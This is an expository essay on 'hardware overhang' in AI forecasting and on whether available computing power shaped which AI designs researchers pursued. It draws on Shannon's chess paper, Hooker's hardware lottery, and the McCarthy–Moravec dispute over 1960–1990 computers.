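# Hardware overhang and how available computing power shapes ideas of what AI is feasible

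## What a hardware overhang is and how computing power is measured

A hardware overhang exists when the world has plenty of computers that could run a capable AI system before anyone has written the software for one. The term comes from AI forecasting. If a capable AI program appeared today and only two or three supercomputers could run it, the program would stay rare and expensive for a while. If millions of ordinary machines could run it, it could spread about as fast as people could copy it.

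The idea of a hardware overhang also bears on why AI took as long as it did, which people usually attribute to either slow computers or missing ideas. If there was an overhang in 1990, for example, computers were already fast enough to run AI programs that nobody had yet written. That would be evidence against the hardware explanation, but weaker evidence than it seems, because a computer that can run a finished program may be far too slow for the research needed to discover it.

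*Hardware overhang* (2018), a short reference page from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines an overhang as a situation in which the world already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems when developers finish the software for them. A single machine that can run one system does not qualify. The hardware must also be available to divert from its present use. A bank's computers, for example, count only to the extent that the bank, or whoever buys or rents them, would use them for AI.

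AI Impacts also describes the alternative, in which developers finish the software while the hardware to run it is still expensive. The first powerful system then costs a great deal to build, and such systems remain rare.

### Where the term came from

The phrase was in use by October 2010, when Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarised a conference talk he had given with Carl Shulman. They started from what they called the hardware argument. In this argument, Moore's law, the long-run tendency of computing to get cheaper, delivers affordable processors of human-level power by, for example, 2040. Those processors lead to human-level AI within thirty years, and human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Critics usually attack the middle step, arguing that people can have good hardware without knowing what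 program to run on it.

Shulman and Sandberg reasoned that if hardware is the obstacle, human-level AI arrives about when the largest affordable machine can just run it, leaving little capacity for more copies. If software is the obstacle, computers keep improving past the necessary level while researchers look for the missing insight, so there is surplus computing power by the time they find it.

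To calculate that surplus, suppose a fixed budget first buys a sufficiently powerful machine in year *H*, the software arrives in year *S*, and computing power per dollar doubles every *d* years. When the software arrives, the same budget buys 2^((*S* − *H*)/*d*) times the necessary power. Bostrom's *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, an essay from around 2000, put the doubling time for computing power over the previous half century at eighteen months to two years. After a twenty-year delay, the budget would buy about 1,000 times the necessary power with a two-year doubling time and about 10,000 times with an eighteen-month one. Even if the delay were known, this range of doubling times would leave the overhang uncertain by a factor of about ten.

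A 2011 blog post, *Future technology merger or trainwreck*, relayed the claim that the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than human-level intelligence requires. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) used the term "computing overhang" and stated its two assumptions, that computing power keeps doubling and that the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find.

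Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a hardware overhang as one reason to expect that a machine at human level might quickly become far more capable. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, summarises his point that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same series, covers a later chapter in which Bostrom links faster hardware progress to a larger overhang and to better chances for small projects, which he considers less likely to be careful about safety.

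One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* doubted that there would be a hardware surplus. If extra hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly replace good software, developers should have been using a great deal of it well before their system reached human level. Another participant suggested that the right algorithm might be so unlike earlier approaches that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does, so nobody has a use for the extra machines before then. The same participant recognized that the sudden jump would then need an explanation that doesn't rely on the overhang. The objection seems right, though it doesn't rule out an overhang. If so, an overhang is most likely where extra hardware did little for the methods people had before the breakthrough, and much less likely where developers were already buying every chip they could get.

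### Later meanings

Writers have since broadened the phrase in at least two ways. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a glossary entry on a discussion forum, uses it for cases where new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke uses the term similarly and asks how old a computer can be and still play chess at world-champion level with a recent program. In this sense, the overhang is the gap between what a machine does with its present software and what it could do with better software.

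The other departure concerns training runs, the long computations in which a system learns from data. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post, suggests that the best candidate for a standard definition of overhang is the extent to which developers could quickly enlarge the largest training runs. If the largest run so far used a tenth of the machines that a company could assemble within months, the next could be ten times larger. An overhang in this sense depends on budgets and supply, and nobody could work out from it how many copies of the finished system would run.

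The post's main advice, though, is to avoid the phrase or define it at every use. When its writer asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, the most common answer was that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer thought this concept was useless because arbitrarily good methods could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so "sufficient" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how good the methods are. A commenter replied that it is still worth discussing the chance that researchers are one or a few easily found insights away from much cheaper AI.

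These two points are compatible. Anyone who claims that the computers of a given year were good enough has to specify a program, or at least a level of programming skill. They can then ask how likely people were to reach that level.

The ambiguity does some harm because the phrase appears in policy arguments. For example, *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (If Anyone Builds It) describes and rejects an overhang argument for racing ahead. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) returned to the AI Impacts definition as the one that matches the original use. That definition is also the most useful for a question about history, and the other senses can simply be called "room for larger training runs" and "better algorithms".

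### Units

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on a decimal number. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Dividing the number of FLOP a task requires by the machine's speed in FLOP/s gives the time the task takes, just as dividing distance by speed gives travel time.

Older writing on AI gives speeds in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is any elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers, copying a number from memory, or jumping to another part of the program. MIPS can't be converted into FLOP/s at a fixed rate, because an old processor could need many instructions for one operation on decimals, while a recent one can perform many such operations with a single instruction. Bostrom reported that IBM's planned supercomputer Blue Gene would exceed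 1 billion MIPS, or 10¹⁵ instructions a second, and that IBM expected it to be ready around 2005.

A speed in FLOP/s also depends on the precision of the numbers used. Computers can store a decimal number in 64 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and arithmetic on 8-bit numbers takes less work. *Summary of Situational Awareness* lists the move from 64-bit to 8-bit numbers as one reason computing power for AI has grown faster than Moore's law, and treats it as a gain that developers can make only once. Part of any long rise in quoted speeds may therefore come from lower precision. Manufacturers also usually quote peak speeds, and real programs run slower because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory.

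### Running, training and development compute

As an example, a small program classifies a plant as healthy or diseased from a photograph of a leaf. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Judging one photograph takes 1 billion FLOP, which is the program's running compute. The makers trained the program on 1 million photographs, going through the whole set 100 times. Processing a photograph took 3 billion FLOP each time, because the program had to work out a correction as well as a judgement, so the training compute came to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The makers did not know at the outset which design would work, so they trained 200 versions, most of them failures, before they had a good one. The development compute includes the training of all these versions.

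| Kind of compute | What it covers | Amount | Time at 10 billion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Judging one photograph | 10⁹ FLOP | 0.1 second |
| Training | Producing the successful version | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | about 1 year |
| Development | All 200 versions | 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 190 years |

This machine would be more than enough to run the finished program, but discovering the program on it would take 190 years, or one year on 190 such machines. The AI Impacts definition covers only the compute needed to run software, so an overhang in that sense can exist when nobody has the machines to find the software.

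Development compute is also the least fixed of these quantities. Developers with a good theory might try only five designs, and careful ones might first test each design on a small sample and discard most of them before using much compute. Developers with plenty of compute can get by with worse ideas about which designs to try.

Training can also create an overhang, because the hardware it requires can run many copies of the system afterwards. Twelve of these machines would finish the successful training run in about a month, and could then judge 120 photographs a second. devrandom makes this argument about large language models, and holds that if such an approach reaches human-level generality, the training hardware could run millions of copies at once. If that is right, the hardware to run systems of this kind is unlikely to be scarce when the software arrives, because the developer must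 own or rent a large surplus of it to produce the software.

### When hardware and ideas both bind

A constraint is binding if relaxing it alone would speed progress. Hardware and ideas could both have been binding constraints on AI. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) reasons that the world will have human-level AI once it has both hardware that matches the brain's computation at a similar cost and software that is at least human-level. On a strict reading of this argument, only whichever arrives later is binding, so faster chips make no difference while the software is missing.

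However, hardware and software can partly substitute for each other. *Superintelligence 27* illustrates this with curves, each joining combinations of hardware and software that play the board game Go equally well. Suppose a program needs 10¹² FLOP to choose a good move but has only a minute per move on a computer that runs at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The computer can perform only 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP in that time. Either a computer twice as fast or a method that needs half the operations would solve the problem, so hardware and ideas both limit progress.

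How much hardware limits performance depends on the method. If each further step of look-ahead in a game multiplies the work by thirty, a computer 900 times faster can search only two steps further, and one a billion times faster about six. As evidence that software is the bottleneck, Sandberg wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. But nobody has a scale on which to measure a billionfold improvement in intelligence, and hardware could have limited progress throughout even if faster computers brought only small gains.

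Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a future case in which AI systems automate AI research and improve the software on a fixed stock of chips. It argues that if this feedback loop accelerates, hardware constraints would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Hardware might still limit the speed of progress, since automated researchers with more chips could presumably run more experiments.

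The same link between chips and experiments makes it harder to tell whether past progress was held back by hardware or by a lack of ideas. Sandberg listed the evolution of new algorithms among the things that better hardware had made possible, along with the growth in the number of clever people who study computer science and invent things. A laboratory where every trial takes a week will test about fifty designs in a year. If none of them works, its members may conclude that they are short of ideas, when a computer a hundred times faster would have let them test five thousand.

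## The argument that designers reject what their own computer cannot run

Slow computers limit how many designs a laboratory can test, and they may also limit which designs people consider testing. Suppose a programmer in 1970 had an idea for recognising faces that needed ten thousand times more computation than any available machine could supply. The programmer would probably have discarded it within minutes, without asking whether it would work on a faster machine. If enough people did this, the slow computers of 1970 could have left AI short of ideas in 1990.

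The argument has five steps:

1. Designers judge an idea for an AI system partly by imagining it running.
2. The machine they imagine is much like the one they use.
3. A design that needs thousands of times more computation looks hopeless on that machine, so they drop it before considering whether it would otherwise work.
4. People rarely write down the designs they drop this way, so later researchers with faster machines don't inherit them.
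5. The stock of known designs therefore reflects the machines of the past as well as what works.

This can be called the flinching argument, because the designer recoils from the computing power an idea needs before weighing its merits. The five steps are a reconstruction from separate sources. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a programmer's dismay at a computationally demanding design, and *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes a whole field favouring ideas that suit its chips.

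The fourth step matters most for a hardware overhang. If researchers return to a discarded design as soon as a machine can run it, they lose little by discarding it, because they couldn't have run it earlier anyway. If computing power doubles every two years, a design that needs 1,000 times more than researchers have can be run in about twenty years. By then its inventor may have left the field. If nobody wrote the design down, it goes unused until someone has the same idea again, and an overhang builds up as computers keep getting faster.

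### A programmer facing 10¹⁴ synapses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the example of memory association, in which a thought or a sight brings a related memory to mind. He supposed that the brain does this by brute force, comparing the current thought with every stored memory at once. He had no particular evidence for this, but it seemed possible because the brain doesn't separate its processor from its memory, so the neurons that store a memory can presumably also compare it with the current thought. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and they all work at the same time.

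An ordinary computer of 2002 performed about 2 billion steps a second, more or less one after another. If each synapse's share of the comparison took one step, comparing a single thought with all memories would take 50,000 seconds, or about fourteen hours. Delays in fetching data from the computer's memory would make it take even longer. Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second, so the brain could in principle make the whole comparison in a two-hundredth of a second. On these figures, the computer is ten million times slower than the brain, and Yudkowsky writes that a programmer "may be tempted to despair".

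He saw two solutions. One was for the programmer to keep the brute-force comparison, make it as efficient as possible, and rely on better hardware for the rest. At the eighteen-month doubling time that Yudkowsky used, hardware alone would close a ten-million-fold gap in about thirty-five years.

The alternative, which Yudkowsky considered scarier and less certain to succeed, is to redesign the process for computer chips. The brain has to do so much in parallel because neurons are slow. Anything a person does in less than a second can involve at most about 200 steps in sequence, while a chip can perform billions. He suggested that "fuzzy hashing" might exploit this difference. In ordinary hashing, a program calculates a number from an item and stores the item at the address with that number, so it can find the item later without searching. A fuzzy hash would give similar memories the same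 address. The program would calculate an address for the current thought and compare the thought only with the few memories stored there.

Suppose the calculation took a million steps, each depending on the one before. The chip would finish it in half a millisecond. Neurons, at 200 steps a second, would need 5,000 seconds, or nearly an hour and a half. A computer that can't imitate what the brain does could therefore still easily run a method that is too slow for a brain to use.

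The method that needs less computation might also make the system less intelligent. If two memories resemble each other in a way that the hash doesn't capture, they get different addresses, and the system misses a connection that a person would find obvious. Yudkowsky thought such a system might still work, perhaps by using longer chains of reasoning.

The example shows why a programmer might be tempted to give up, but it is hypothetical and doesn't show that real programmers did. It is also unusually favourable to the expensive design, because the programmer has a working brain as evidence that something of the kind can succeed, and doubts only whether a computer can run it. Someone who invents a new and expensive design has no such evidence and would presumably abandon it sooner.

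### Trading understanding for hardware

In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2007) argued that better hardware reduces how much people need to understand to build an AI. If so, the minimum computing power needed for AI falls as builders learn more.

Evolution is the extreme case of hardware without understanding. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky described it as a process of design and testing in which the designer has no intelligence. Evolution produced human minds by keeping the random changes that helped, over a very long time.

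The same paper contains a smaller example of the trade-off, although Yudkowsky used it to make a different point. He imagined researchers who want a computer to add any two 32-bit numbers but don't know how addition works, so they try to store the sum of every possible pair in a table. Each number has 2³² possible values, so the table needs 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion. At four bytes each, these would fill about 74 billion gigabytes. Researchers who knew how to add digit by digit and carry would need about 32 simple steps and almost no storage.

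In Yudkowsky's story, hopeful futurists blame the failure of "Artificial Addition" on inadequate computing power. They are partly right, because a large enough computer could hold the table of sums, but they would be wrong to conclude that addition requires such a computer. Yudkowsky was criticising AI projects that tried to write down facts about the world without building the processes people use to derive them. He admitted that the analogy was partly unfair.

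The trade-off strengthens the flinching argument because people with small computers can run only the designs that require the most insight. If they never consider other designs, they may conclude that AI requires more insight than it does.

But the addition table also shows why it can be right to drop a design that needs too much computing power. The table's absurd size is a good reason to suspect that the researchers have missed something, and a team whose computer couldn't hold it would have more reason to look for a better method. A designer can't tell from the computing requirements alone whether an idea is bad or just needs better hardware.

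### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. This institutional version of the argument depends on the chips manufacturers sell and the programming languages people know, so it would apply even to designers with excellent imaginations.

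Hooker traces the problem to the decades in which general-purpose processors improved quickly and predictably. A specialised chip was a poor investment, because the next generation of ordinary processors might overtake it. AI researchers could not influence chip design, so they treated hardware as fixed and worked around it.

Specialised chips have since returned, but developing a new one typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, and it makes commercial sense only if the chip will be used for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for methods that already have paying customers. Those methods then run faster, which presumably attracts more researchers and customers. Someone with an unusual idea has to test it on chips designed for other methods.

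Hooker's example from recent research is the capsule network, a design for recognising images. Its inventors wanted to improve on standard networks, which poorly handle rotated objects and the way parts fit together into wholes. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard on the difficulty of training capsule networks. Capsule networks run reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very badly on chips optimised for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of the computation in a standard network.

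The obstacle here is the kind of computation as well as the amount. A laboratory with a thousand times more of the same chips could run a larger capsule network, but it could also run a much larger standard network, which would still make better use of the chips. A chart of total computing power over time would not show this effect.

Programming languages can have a similar influence. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn Lisp or Prolog, which are convenient for logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker argues that this convenience helps explain why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long. Her main historical case is the late acceptance of neural networks, which she attributes largely to unsuitable hardware.

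These examples are better evidence that tools affect which ideas succeed than that they affect which ideas people have. In Hooker's own account, Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that people could have programmed for any kind of calculation, in 1837. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making sufficiently precise parts. He plainly didn't reject the design for lack of machinery, yet Hooker finds no continuous path from Babbage's work to modern computing, and others had to rediscover ideas such as the stored program a century later. A field can apparently lose an idea it lacks the tools to build, even after someone has worked it out in detail.

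Another of Hooker's examples suggests that unsuitable hardware doesn't always stop an idea. Researchers developed successful ways to shrink neural networks by deleting individual connections, although the chips and supporting software then available couldn't take full advantage of the deletions. Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to do so. But these methods improved a kind of network that already had many commercial users, which gave manufacturers an obvious reason to accommodate them. Manufacturers would be less likely to accommodate an unfamiliar design with no users.

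It is also hard, as Hooker acknowledges, to work out whether a losing idea would have succeeded on different hardware. If a method is slower on every existing machine, its supporters have to argue that it would be faster on a hypothetical one, and people can imagine such a machine for any failed idea.

### Designing first for an unlimited computer

To avoid rejecting ideas that their own computer cannot run, designers could first ask how to solve a problem with unlimited computation, and only then look for a method that needs less. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess is a good example of this approach.

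Shannon started with a method for playing perfectly. A program could follow every continuation of the game to its end and mark each final position as a win, a loss or a draw. It could then work backwards, assuming each player always chooses the best move, to find the value of every move in the current position. He estimated that one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities. A game of forty moves therefore has about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, continuations, far too many for any computer to follow.

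Shannon could still use the perfect method to work out what a practical program had to approximate. Such a program could stop looking ahead after a few moves and use a formula to estimate who was ahead, for example by counting the pieces. Even looking three moves ahead for each side meant evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than sixteen minutes at a million positions a second. Shannon then discussed how a program might examine only the more promising moves.

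This exercise separates knowing no method from knowing one that is too slow, two situations that feel similar to a designer who is stuck. A designer who knows a slow method can start looking for shortcuts. The brute-force comparison of memories could serve the same purpose as Shannon's perfect chess program. A programmer could run it and fuzzy hashing on the same small collection of memories, then count the associations that fuzzy hashing missed.

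The approach works best when people can say exactly what a solution is. Chess qualifies because it has precise rules and a definition of winning. Someone writing a translation program would still have to specify what makes a translation good, however fast the computer. A solution that uses unlimited computation can also be useless as a guide to one that needs less. Storing every answer in an addition table, for example, doesn't suggest the idea of carrying.

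Shannon's paper also counts a little against the argument that designers reject what their own computers cannot run, because it describes a method that no computer could run. But one careful mathematician may not be typical of designers, and chess players were already used to thinking about continuations they couldn't follow to the end.

### Bias or good sense

Avoiding designs that nobody can test may be sensible. Programs rarely work at the first attempt, and people can't correct the mistakes in one that never finishes running. The best design also changes with the machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that carefully hand-written programs gave the best results in robot vision at 1 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS there were so many settings that learning programs adjusted them better than people did. A designer with a 1 MIPS machine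 who ignored learning programs might have been making the right choice.

People can sometimes test a design that is too demanding for their computer by waiting longer for the result. Moravec inferred that finding three-dimensional objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS partly from demonstrations that took about an hour at 10 MIPS. Researchers ran those demonstrations even though their machine was a thousand times too slow for practical use. At the same speed, each trial of a task a thousand times more demanding would take about six weeks, and one a million times more demanding would take more than a century. Step 3 of the flinching argument therefore looks weak for designs that are a thousand times too demanding, at least when a few trials are enough, and much stronger for designs that are a million times too demanding.

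Even if every researcher sensibly works on what the current machine can run, and nobody has a reason to publish designs it can't run, later researchers inherit a selection that fits old machines. The remedy depends on why designers reject the other designs. Those who do so by reflex could do better just by thinking about faster computers, as Shannon did. But designers who are making a sensible choice need the faster computers themselves, or funding that lets them work on something with no results for ten years.

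People used to powerful computers may have the opposite bias and overlook designs that need little computing power. Hooker writes that programmers neglected efficient software for decades because they trusted hardware to make up for the waste. She compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats, with work published a year later that handled the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Comparing the number of processors exaggerates the difference, since a graphics chip performs many operations at once, but the later group still needed far less hardware.

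Waste can build up in software without anyone choosing a slow method, according to an MIT News article. Someone who needs a program that recognises only "yes" and "no" may adapt one that recognises a wide range of words, because that is quicker than writing a new one. If each adaptation is 80% as efficient as a custom solution, twenty layers of them are about 1% as efficient (0.8²⁰).

Either bias could produce a hardware overhang, but they leave different designs undiscovered. Flinching makes people miss designs that needed more computing power than the machines of the time had, while carelessness about efficiency makes them miss designs that those machines could have run easily. So if a recent program works well on a computer from 1990, that is weak evidence of flinching in 1990, because nobody then had reason to reject the program for the computing power needed to run it. The resources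 needed to develop it might still have put designers off.

A rival explanation for why some designs are well known has little to do with hardware. Yudkowsky observed that the methods AI researchers kept reusing, such as search trees and neural networks, work without a large existing system. He contrasted them with EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. It produced impressive though disputed results, but later projects hardly used its ideas. Yudkowsky guessed that this was because Lenat's code wasn't open and the design was too complex to rebuild in an afternoon. On this account, designs survive because they save programmers' time. The survival of neural networks fits this explanation better than the hardware one, since a basic network is easy to write but can take a lot of computing power to train. However, people could also make networks small enough for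 whatever computer they had.

Old papers, notebooks and grant proposals could provide some evidence. If researchers sensibly postponed designs that needed too much computing power, some of these documents should describe such designs as too slow, and other people should have taken them up soon after the hardware improved. If researchers rejected such designs without seriously considering them, the designs should be missing from the documents until machines could run them, even where the necessary mathematics was much older. Missing designs are weak evidence, however, because they would also be missing if they were just hard to think of.

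An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give programmers an unfamiliar problem, tell a random half that they have a laptop and the rest that they have a data centre, and ask everyone to list all the approaches they can think of, including impractical ones. If both groups list the same approaches that need a lot of computing power, and the laptop group only rules them out afterwards, the laptop group is being sensible. If those approaches are missing from the laptop group's lists, the group is flinching from them. If the data-centre group misses approaches that need little computing power and that the laptop group finds, it has the opposite bias. The researchers could then run every approach on the same large machine to see whether the missing ones were any good. This would test only what people overlook in an afternoon, and someone who has used slow computers for thirty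 years might overlook much more.

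## What AI researchers said and which machines they had, 1956 to 2000

Documents from the period can show whether leading researchers thought their computers were fast enough, which computers they used, and whether they described designs too slow to run. Much of this evidence comes from a dispute between John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, and Hans Moravec, his student at Stanford.

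### Programs as the main obstacle

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow, and have too little memory, to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they thought the major obstacle was that people couldn't write programs that took full advantage of the machines they already had.

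Marvin Minsky developed this view with Seymour Papert, his colleague at MIT. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970), written for the defence agency that funded them, considered programs that prove theorems. These programs did well with a few carefully chosen facts, but with more facts the work grew exponentially and they ground to a halt. Under what Minsky and Papert called the "power theory", the solution would be new kinds of computer or better search methods, whereas under the "knowledge theory" it would be to give the program better-organised facts, models and rules of thumb.

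Minsky and Papert favoured knowledge over power, though they admitted that the contrast was a caricature. They thought a program that knew enough might need only a trivial method of deduction, and even the most powerful method would be useless without knowledge. Their "power" included better algorithms, so they could reject the power theory without believing that their computers were fast enough.

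Their proposal is also a counterexample to the fourth step of the flinching argument, that people rarely write down designs that need too much computing power. Minsky and Papert wanted programs to contain "demons", dormant routines that wait for a kind of event and then intervene. A chess demon, for example, could intercept any proposed king move and check whether castling still mattered. They described the general idea even though watching for such events took a lot of computation, and the version of the system they could use ran demons efficiently only if the trigger was a simple pattern.

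Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. A journalist's quotation is weaker evidence than Minsky's own writing, and this one doesn't mention hardware. But if computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows only sixteenfold in eight years, so anyone who made that forecast presumably didn't think the machines of 1970 were a million times too slow.

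### McCarthy and Moravec

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that the computers in AI laboratories had about a millionth of the brain's power, and said this gap had distorted the field's work. He compared AI to flight. An aircraft with a weak engine is extremely hard to design, but with a strong enough engine even a badly shaped one will fly, and its builders can then improve it by experiment. He claimed that people already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, but their machines couldn't run them, so they had to look for solutions that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that any existed.

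In a later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (revised in 1978), Moravec (1976) described a program from his own research that steered a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. Each picture took the computer several minutes, and Moravec often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped, so each trial took hours. Many promising changes would have made the program ten or a hundred times slower. For instance, taking pictures more often than every two feet needed very little programming and would almost certainly have helped, but trials would have lasted days or weeks.

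Moravec wrote these ideas down and put them off until he had a faster machine, so slow hardware delayed at least one project. One would expect this from a designer who sensibly postpones designs that need too much computing power. It isn't an example of flinching, because he had already judged that the ideas would probably work.

McCarthy replied within three weeks. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, made three claims that are easy to run together:

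- Current ideas in AI might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, which was a thousand times more than Moravec asked for.
- Present computers could reach human-level intelligence, and "perhaps human-level vision", if people programmed them well enough.
- The shortest path to AI might nevertheless include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted.

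McCarthy's last claim concedes a lot, but it is consistent with the others. He thought the computers of 1976 had enough running compute for a good program, and he allowed that people might find it sooner with far more development compute.

McCarthy based his best argument on Moravec's own figures. Moravec estimated that one simple operation on a million-pixel picture, such as subtracting the local average from each point, took 160 seconds on a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. He thought human vision did the equivalent of about a thousand such operations on each picture. A PDP-10 would therefore need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process one picture fully, and a newer model would need about nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that amount of computer time, so if Moravec knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could have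 run it once and shown people the result. McCarthy called the claim about known solutions "simply false".

This is a good reply to the claim that the solutions were known, but a weaker one to the claim that slow machines were delaying research. A trial that required thirty pictures would take eleven days on the newer machine, and a hundred such trials would take about three years.

McCarthy's view changed little over the next thirty years. In written interview answers in *AI: The Second Wave*, McCarthy (1987) said that human-level AI might take 5 to 500 years because of conceptual problems that nobody had formulated. He compared the wait to the century between Mendel's work and the discovery of the genetic code, and didn't list slow computers among the obstacles. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if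 only we knew how to program them".

He also wrote that if a program needs a lot of computation to match people, this shows that its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. Chess programs were his main example. Results from a large computer can hardly count against this view, because both a failure and a success that took a great deal of computation can be blamed on a lack of ideas. The way to support McCarthy's view is to find the efficient program and run it on an old machine, as hippke proposed for chess.

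In his essay *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec narrowed his objection to the claim that existing hardware was sufficient. He allowed that the claim could seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing", because the eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. McCarthy's "perhaps" about vision suggests that he also saw a difference between reasoning and sensing.

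### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The strongest part of Moravec's case is his history of the machines. Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, a chart from his book *Robot*, estimated that the computing power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers became far cheaper during this time, but AI researchers used the savings to buy cheaper machines, and more of them, instead of faster ones. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gave rounded prices:

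| Period | Price of a typical AI computer | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1 million | 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1993 | A few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS |
| 1997 | A few thousand dollars | Over 100 MIPS |

Moravec's explanation was mostly about funding. The United States spent heavily on defence research after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and AI researchers got access to the supercomputers of the time. Budgets fell after the Vietnam War. The price of an AI computer stopped falling around 1990, and further improvements went into speed. *AI's Sudden Boil*, an updated version of the chart, shows computing power doubling every year from 1990 and reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

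At the late-1980s price in the table, $10 million would have bought 1,000 MIPS. A laboratory that spent as much on a single machine as laboratories did in the 1960s might therefore have had the computing power of the year 2000 more than ten years early. This assumes that one large machine costs no more per MIPS than a thousand small ones and is just as easy to use.

The flat line also leaves out the gain from no longer sharing a machine. Moravec wrote in the 1970s that sharing a PDP-10 with other users cut each person's computing power to about a tenth. Someone who moved from a shared 1 MIPS machine to their own 1 MIPS workstation therefore got up to ten times as much computing power.

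The choice of programming language had a similarly large effect. Moravec estimated that using a reasonably efficient high-level language instead of machine code slowed programs by another factor of ten, and that using an interpreter, which translates a program while it runs, could slow them by ten more. AI researchers often used Lisp anyway because a good Lisp program was much easier to write, which suggests that programming effort was scarce too.

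Computer chess was the main exception to the plateau. Computer companies lent their most powerful machines because the game was prestigious, and engineers built special chess hardware. The best program reached world-champion strength in 1997. Moravec suspected there were less visible exceptions in petroleum exploration and intelligence gathering, where good results were valuable enough to pay for the largest computers.

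Chess may be only a limited example of what other parts of AI could have done with better machines. A chess program can use extra speed simply by looking further ahead, but a program that understands stories has no equally obvious use for it. Chess also attracted talented designers, and Moravec himself credited some of its progress to a handful of good ideas.

### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (March 1998), the economist Robin Hanson raised two objections to Moravec's history. He first asked whether progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the most powerful one that any AI researcher can use. If it depends on the median, AI would advance faster if funders dismissed most researchers and gave the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the most powerful, the plateau in ordinary machines is weak evidence, and Moravec needed to show that nobody in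 AI had anything better. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors working at once.

Moravec replied that only a few exceptional areas had supercomputers, since most were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. He gave two reasons why AI had so little computing power. The minor one was that McCarthy and others didn't think more was necessary, and passed this attitude on to generations of students. The major one was that AI never had enough money to buy and maintain a supercomputer. This last claim is hard to reconcile with his statement that AI researchers had access to $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s, unless he meant that they borrowed time on other people's.

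In 1992 Moravec also tried a Connection Machine himself, during a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the company that made it. He used a model with 4,096 processors linked in a grid to run his robot mapping program. The program combined sensor readings into a map of the robot's surroundings. The readings and the map formed separate grids, which the program repeatedly had to line up in different ways, and passing data between the processors to do this took too long. Moravec tried about half a dozen versions of the program and never got more than about 40 MIPS, while the ordinary workstation on his desk gave him 20.

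He reported that other users had the same trouble and that the Connection Machines in AI laboratories got very little use. Ordinary processors soon caught up with special-purpose computers for robot vision, a drawback Hooker had described. The special-purpose machines usually took about five years to become usable, and ordinary computers, doubling in speed every eighteen months, became ten times faster in that time.

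This partly answers Hanson, because the most powerful machine a researcher could get was sometimes little better than an ordinary one. But it weakens the case that AI needed only more money for hardware, since laboratories that got an expensive machine could hardly use it at times. Moravec's program was particularly ill-suited to the Connection Machine, though he said the machine was very good at more regular calculations.

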